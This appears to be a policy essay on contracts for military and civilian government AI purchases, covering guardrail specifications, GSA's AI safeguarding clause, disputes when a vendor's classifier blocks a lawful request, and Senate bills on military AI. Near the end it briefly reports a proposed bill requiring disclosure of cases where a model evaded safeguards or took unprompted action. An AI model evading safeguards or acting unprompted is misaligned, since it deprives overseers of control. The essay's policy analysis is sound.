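| Notice and retesting | The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, a classifier or a cut-off. The old version stays in use until the new one passes. The vendor may tighten a safeguard at once if it tells the buyer within 24 hours. |
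| Suspension | If the system fails a test, or the tester finds a forbidden use, the tester may suspend the affected function or office for up to 14 days. All other users keep their access. |
| Precedence | If the specification conflicts with any other term, including a licence for lawful uses or the vendor's usage policy, the specification prevails. Only a signed amendment that names this clause can change that. |

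The first clause mentions data as well as tasks because a trial can do harm by itself, as at the Royal Free.

A vendor that is still owed 40 percent of the price has a good reason to repair a failing classifier, but a buyer that would rather not have the safeguard loses nothing by withholding the money. The limit on accounts puts pressure on that buyer, and a vendor that hosts the model can enforce the limit by not opening more accounts.

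The audit clause gives the records to the tester rather than the vendor because a military customer is unlikely to let a company's staff read its classified work at will. It might let a few people with security clearances read it for a defined task.

The suspension clause gives the tester the power to suspend the system for the same reason. But a tester could wrongly suspend it during a military operation, when even a day's interruption might be too long. The parties could list functions that nobody may suspend without a few hours' warning, although every addition to the list weakens the specification.

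Under the notice clause, loosening a safeguard takes longer than tightening one. A change that reduces refusals can usually wait 30 days, but a newly discovered way around a classifier may need fixing that night. A rushed fix can block legitimate work, so the buyer needs to know about it quickly.

The precedence clause ends with a rule about amendments because AI contracts change often. Amendments turned OpenAI's prototype agreement into a classified deployment. Without that rule, the parties could add a broad lawful-use clause in year two that overrides the specification, without anyone having discussed that effect.

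### How GSA wrote its own clause

The General Services Administration has drafted several of these terms for civilian purchases. It published a first version of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, revised it in June, and issued a final text at the end of September.

| Subject | March draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose" | June: only the work that the contract or order defines |
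| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Forbidden | June: GSA removes the ban |
| Government testing | The government may run its own benchmarks on the deployed system at any time | Final text keeps a right to automated assessments |
| Weakened guardrails | The contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying the change | Final text keeps a seven-day limit |
| Suspension | Until the contractor has dealt with performance problems | Final text: at any time |
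| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs if it broke the rules on "unbiased AI" | Final text caps the contractor's share at 25 percent of the affected order |

The right to run benchmarks is the most useful term for a guardrail specification. Under the March draft, the government could test the product as its own staff used it and keep the test material secret. The contractor had to supply the tools to run the tests automatically. But the draft set no pass mark and didn't require anyone to run a test. If an agency found that a safeguard missed 8 percent of forbidden requests, it could suspend the system or keep using it.

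The seven-day rule is weaker than it may sound, because the seven days start only when the vendor discovers the problem. Suppose a vendor updates its model on 1 June and discovers on 10 June that the update has weakened a safeguard. It could comply by reporting this on 17 June, after officials had used the weaker version for more than two weeks. Another term in the March draft would have helped more. Contractors were to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before withdrawing the old one. An agency could have used that time to repeat its tests.

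The draft barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but added that this did not oblige anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore have argued that it could keep refusals trained into the model, but it would probably have had to switch off a separate classifier that enforced the same policy. That would have discouraged vendors from using separate classifiers, which are the easiest safeguards to adjust and test.

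The draft also required "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning that nobody at the vendor could read it unless this was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This is a sensible protection for confidential work, but it would have stopped a vendor from searching the logs for breaches of its own limits. The vendor had almost no way to check the government, even though the draft gave the government several ways to check the vendor.

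The draft allowed the parties to an individual order to revise the paragraphs on licensing and refusals together, so an agency could have agreed to keep a vendor's limits. They could not have revised the paragraph on government testing this way.

### What changed by October

Companies objected strongly to the March draft. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* lists the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals among the biggest practical concerns for contractors whose products have built-in guardrails. GSA removed both in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) adds that the revised licence covered only the commercially available features needed for the work, and that contractors had to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. The June text also required the government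 to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, that it became effective on 19 October, and that it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into regulation. Officers may also retrofit it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

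Wiley also reports that the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service. That rule matters less than it did in March, because a vendor's ban on surveillance conflicts with a licence for every lawful purpose but may not conflict with a licence to summarise benefit claims.

Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a "significant improvement". Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", but the term is undefined, so the government can decide after testing what counts as failure. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that she did not know exactly what the term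 meant, and asked for requirements that contractors and a reasonably educated public could understand.

### Guidance from the budget office and the EU

The White House budget office's memo M-25-22 advises civilian agencies on AI contract terms. It encourages them to monitor and test an AI product throughout the contract, avoid depending on one vendor, and ask for notice before the vendor adds new AI features. It leaves the standards to each agency and does not cover national security systems.

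The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers are closer to a specification. The version for high-risk systems makes the supplier responsible for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and includes annexes where the parties can write the details. But the clauses are voluntary, and they deliberately leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. A buyer that only attached them would have a good description of the supplier's duties, but the clauses would not stop the buyer from using or paying for a system that fails. The clauses are based on the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

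None of the three sets a miss rate. GSA's clause gives the buyer the most direct power to test and suspend, and the EU's clauses give the most detail on what the supplier must build.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful use

Suppose the Pentagon has lawfully bought phone-location data. An American has met a suspected foreign agent, so an analyst asks a model to use the data to list everywhere the American went in May. Pentagon lawyers approve the search, but the vendor's classifier blocks it. The contract's wording determines whether the lawyers' approval or the vendor's block prevails.

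| Wording | Who prevails on paper | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer may use the system for any lawful purpose, and no term mentions safeguards | Probably the buyer | Whether a right to use a product includes a promise that it will do everything lawful |
| The same, with a ban on refusals based on vendor policy, as in GSA's March draft | The buyer | Whether the policy was "discretionary", and whether the refusal came from the model's weights |
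| Any lawful use, with full discretion for the vendor over its safeguards, as OpenAI describes its agreement | Unclear | Which term limits the other |
| Use only for the work that the contract defines, as in GSA's June revision | The vendor, if the search falls outside that work | How broadly the contract describes the work |
| Any lawful use "subject to the specification" | The vendor if the specification forbids the search, otherwise the buyer | Whether the search resembles the forbidden examples |
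| The same, but a named official may override a block in writing | The buyer, once the official has signed | Whether officials sign too readily |

OpenAI's position in the third row is stronger than it first appears, because the two terms can be read as compatible. The Pentagon may be free to ask for anything lawful while the system remains free to decline, just as a van rental company may let a customer drive on any public road without promising that the van can reach 100 miles an hour. GSA's March draft ruled out that argument by adding a duty to answer.

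The Pentagon could reply that a right to use a system is worth little if the vendor can block any use it chooses. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo supports this argument, but a memo does not bind a company unless the contract incorporates it.

Whatever the contract's terms, the party that controls the software initially decides whether a search runs. The terms determine which party has to justify itself afterwards. If the vendor hosts the model, the search stays blocked until the vendor lifts the block, even if the vendor is in breach. If the Pentagon runs its own copy, it can switch off the classifier, leaving the vendor to object.

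The fifth row is the best starting point for a contract because it makes the parties argue about examples before anyone needs an answer. It still needs a procedure for urgent cases, which might read:

> If a safeguard blocks a request that the specification does not forbid, the vendor will lift the block within four hours. If the parties disagree about what the specification forbids, the block stands until the adjudicator named in this contract decides, which must happen within 24 hours. A named official may override the block to protect life, and must report each override to the Pentagon's inspector general within seven days.

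Four hours would be reasonable for a research report but too long when a missile is approaching a ship. The parties would have to decide in advance whether the system may be used for such urgent tasks. The override could also be abused, but the reports would help reveal it. Three overrides in a year are probably real emergencies, but if there are three hundred in a month, the limit probably no longer applies in practice.

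### Why remedies come too late

Under most federal contracts, a vendor that believes the government has broken a usage limit must keep working and pursue its claim later under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman explains that the remedy is usually money and may come months or years after the disputed use. The government can also end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to it, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

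Money is a particularly poor remedy for a breached limit on surveillance. Damages normally compensate a party to the contract for its losses, and a vendor may lose nothing if its customer tracks the wrong people. The people tracked are harmed, but they are not parties to the contract. The contract could set a fixed payment for each breach, but a payment from a public budget to a company would also do little for the people tracked.

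Damages work better when a vendor's safeguard fails, because the government can at least measure what it spent on replacing the product. GSA's cap limits recovery of one part of that spending, the cost of removing the vendor's system. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million for removal, even if it cost more.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, so the parties can include a much faster dispute process, such as the 24-hour adjudicator above, if someone asks for it before signing. An adjudicator with a security clearance could also see evidence that would be hard to present in open court. Without an agreed dispute process, the vendor may have no way to object short of going to court or withdrawing its product.

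Withdrawing a system is hard once the customer depends on it, and the fighting may end before a dispute is settled. In a sworn statement cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to work that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. A 30-day dispute would have lasted more than seven times as long as those strikes.

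A threat to suspend a system is therefore credible only if the customer can cope without it. Partial suspension and terms that make it easier to leave both help. GSA's March draft required contractors to let agencies export their data in open formats, complete enough to rebuild in another system. A military buyer could add a yearly exercise in which one office works for two days without the AI. If the office can't manage, the buyer learns that it would struggle to use its right to suspend, and it can address the problem before a crisis.

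### Who should set the limits?

Pentagon leaders hold that elected officials and the commanders who answer to them should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The armed forces also need consistent rules, which would be hard to maintain if each of eight suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses. OpenAI's Sam Altman largely accepts this position, and told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

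The weakness of this position is that the executive branch would both use the system and judge whether the use was lawful. Tillipman points out that under an "any lawful use" clause, the government is the first and often the only interpreter at the time. Voters can't hold a president to account for classified uses they never hear about. Congress is also elected, so the argument against a vendor's veto doesn't justify leaving everything to the Pentagon.

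Vendors have a different claim, that they know how their models fail. If Anthropic was right that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a general's order to use it that way would not have made it reliable. But vendors have commercial reasons to exaggerate or hide a model's faults, and one company's refusal does little if a rival accepts the work.

Anthropic defended two kinds of limit. One depends on a factual question, whether a model can tell a soldier from a civilian. The vendor has relevant evidence about this, and an independent tester can check it. The other depends on a political question, whether the government should be allowed to build a profile of every citizen. Knowing how to train a model gives a company no special authority to answer that for the country. The company may still refuse to sell for that purpose, as any business may decline work it finds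 objectionable. It is harder to say whether it may accept the contract and keep a switch that enforces its view.

Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should decide such questions. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can rewrite it in private or, as OpenAI did, announce new terms on social media. A statute would follow public debate, bind every vendor and office, and remain in force when the government changes suppliers. She adds that the administration is removing many standard purchasing rules, which leaves more to what each company can negotiate.

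The main objection to a statute is that Congress moves slowly and writes in general terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their surveillance language in three days, but a statute may take years and then use a phrase as loose as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The executive branch would still interpret the statute, often in secret. Tillipman's case seems strongest for the political limits, where durability and public consent matter most. A statute would be a poor place to set a classifier's maximum miss rate, which may need to change with each new model, but it could require the Pentagon to set one before use.

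### The Senate's proposals

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026. The one that went furthest came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defence. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it into the base text of the annual defence bill. The committee finished its work on 10 June.

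The committee's text would turn the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The system would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The text would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it largely supports the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them.

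These provisions would supply some of the records and controls that a binding contract needs, but they are vague about results. They would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems are robust enough to "minimize failures", but they give no figure. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Liang finds the text on domestic surveillance less specific than that of the other Democratic bills.

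Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act comes closer to a measurable requirement. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists three prohibited uses, the first of which is launching nuclear weapons. Just Security reports that the bill also calls for evidence that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained human operators. The Pentagon's Maven system would have failed this standard in early tests, when it recognised tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent of the time in snow.

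Matching the human error rate may still not be enough. The US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign, about ten times as many as it could process before Maven. Suppose analysts review 100 targets a day and get 16 wrong. A system that gets only 10 percent wrong would meet that standard, but at 1,000 targets a day it would make 100 errors, about six times as many as the analysts.

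Adam Schiff's bill would require testing in realistic conditions with civilians present, regardless of how the Pentagon made the purchase. This requirement would cover other transaction agreements, which otherwise contain only the tests the parties negotiate. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

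In October, Gillibrand and the Republican Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill on reporting. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted action. They would report security incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours and worrying behaviour within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers' safeguards, but the bill as Vincent describes it does not make the use of a system conditional on what contractors report. Which contracts it covers might also depend on whether officials count a deal's ceiling or the sum they first commit, which was far smaller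 in OpenAI's prototype contract.

The House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and to consider many of the same issues, but left more to the department's judgment. President Trump had already ordered a rewrite on 5 June. The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's agreement depends partly on Pentagon policy, so a looser directive could also weaken that limit.

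Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by 15 October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong guardrails in the final version. The two chambers had not yet agreed on a single text, so the Senate's rules on military AI could still change or be dropped.
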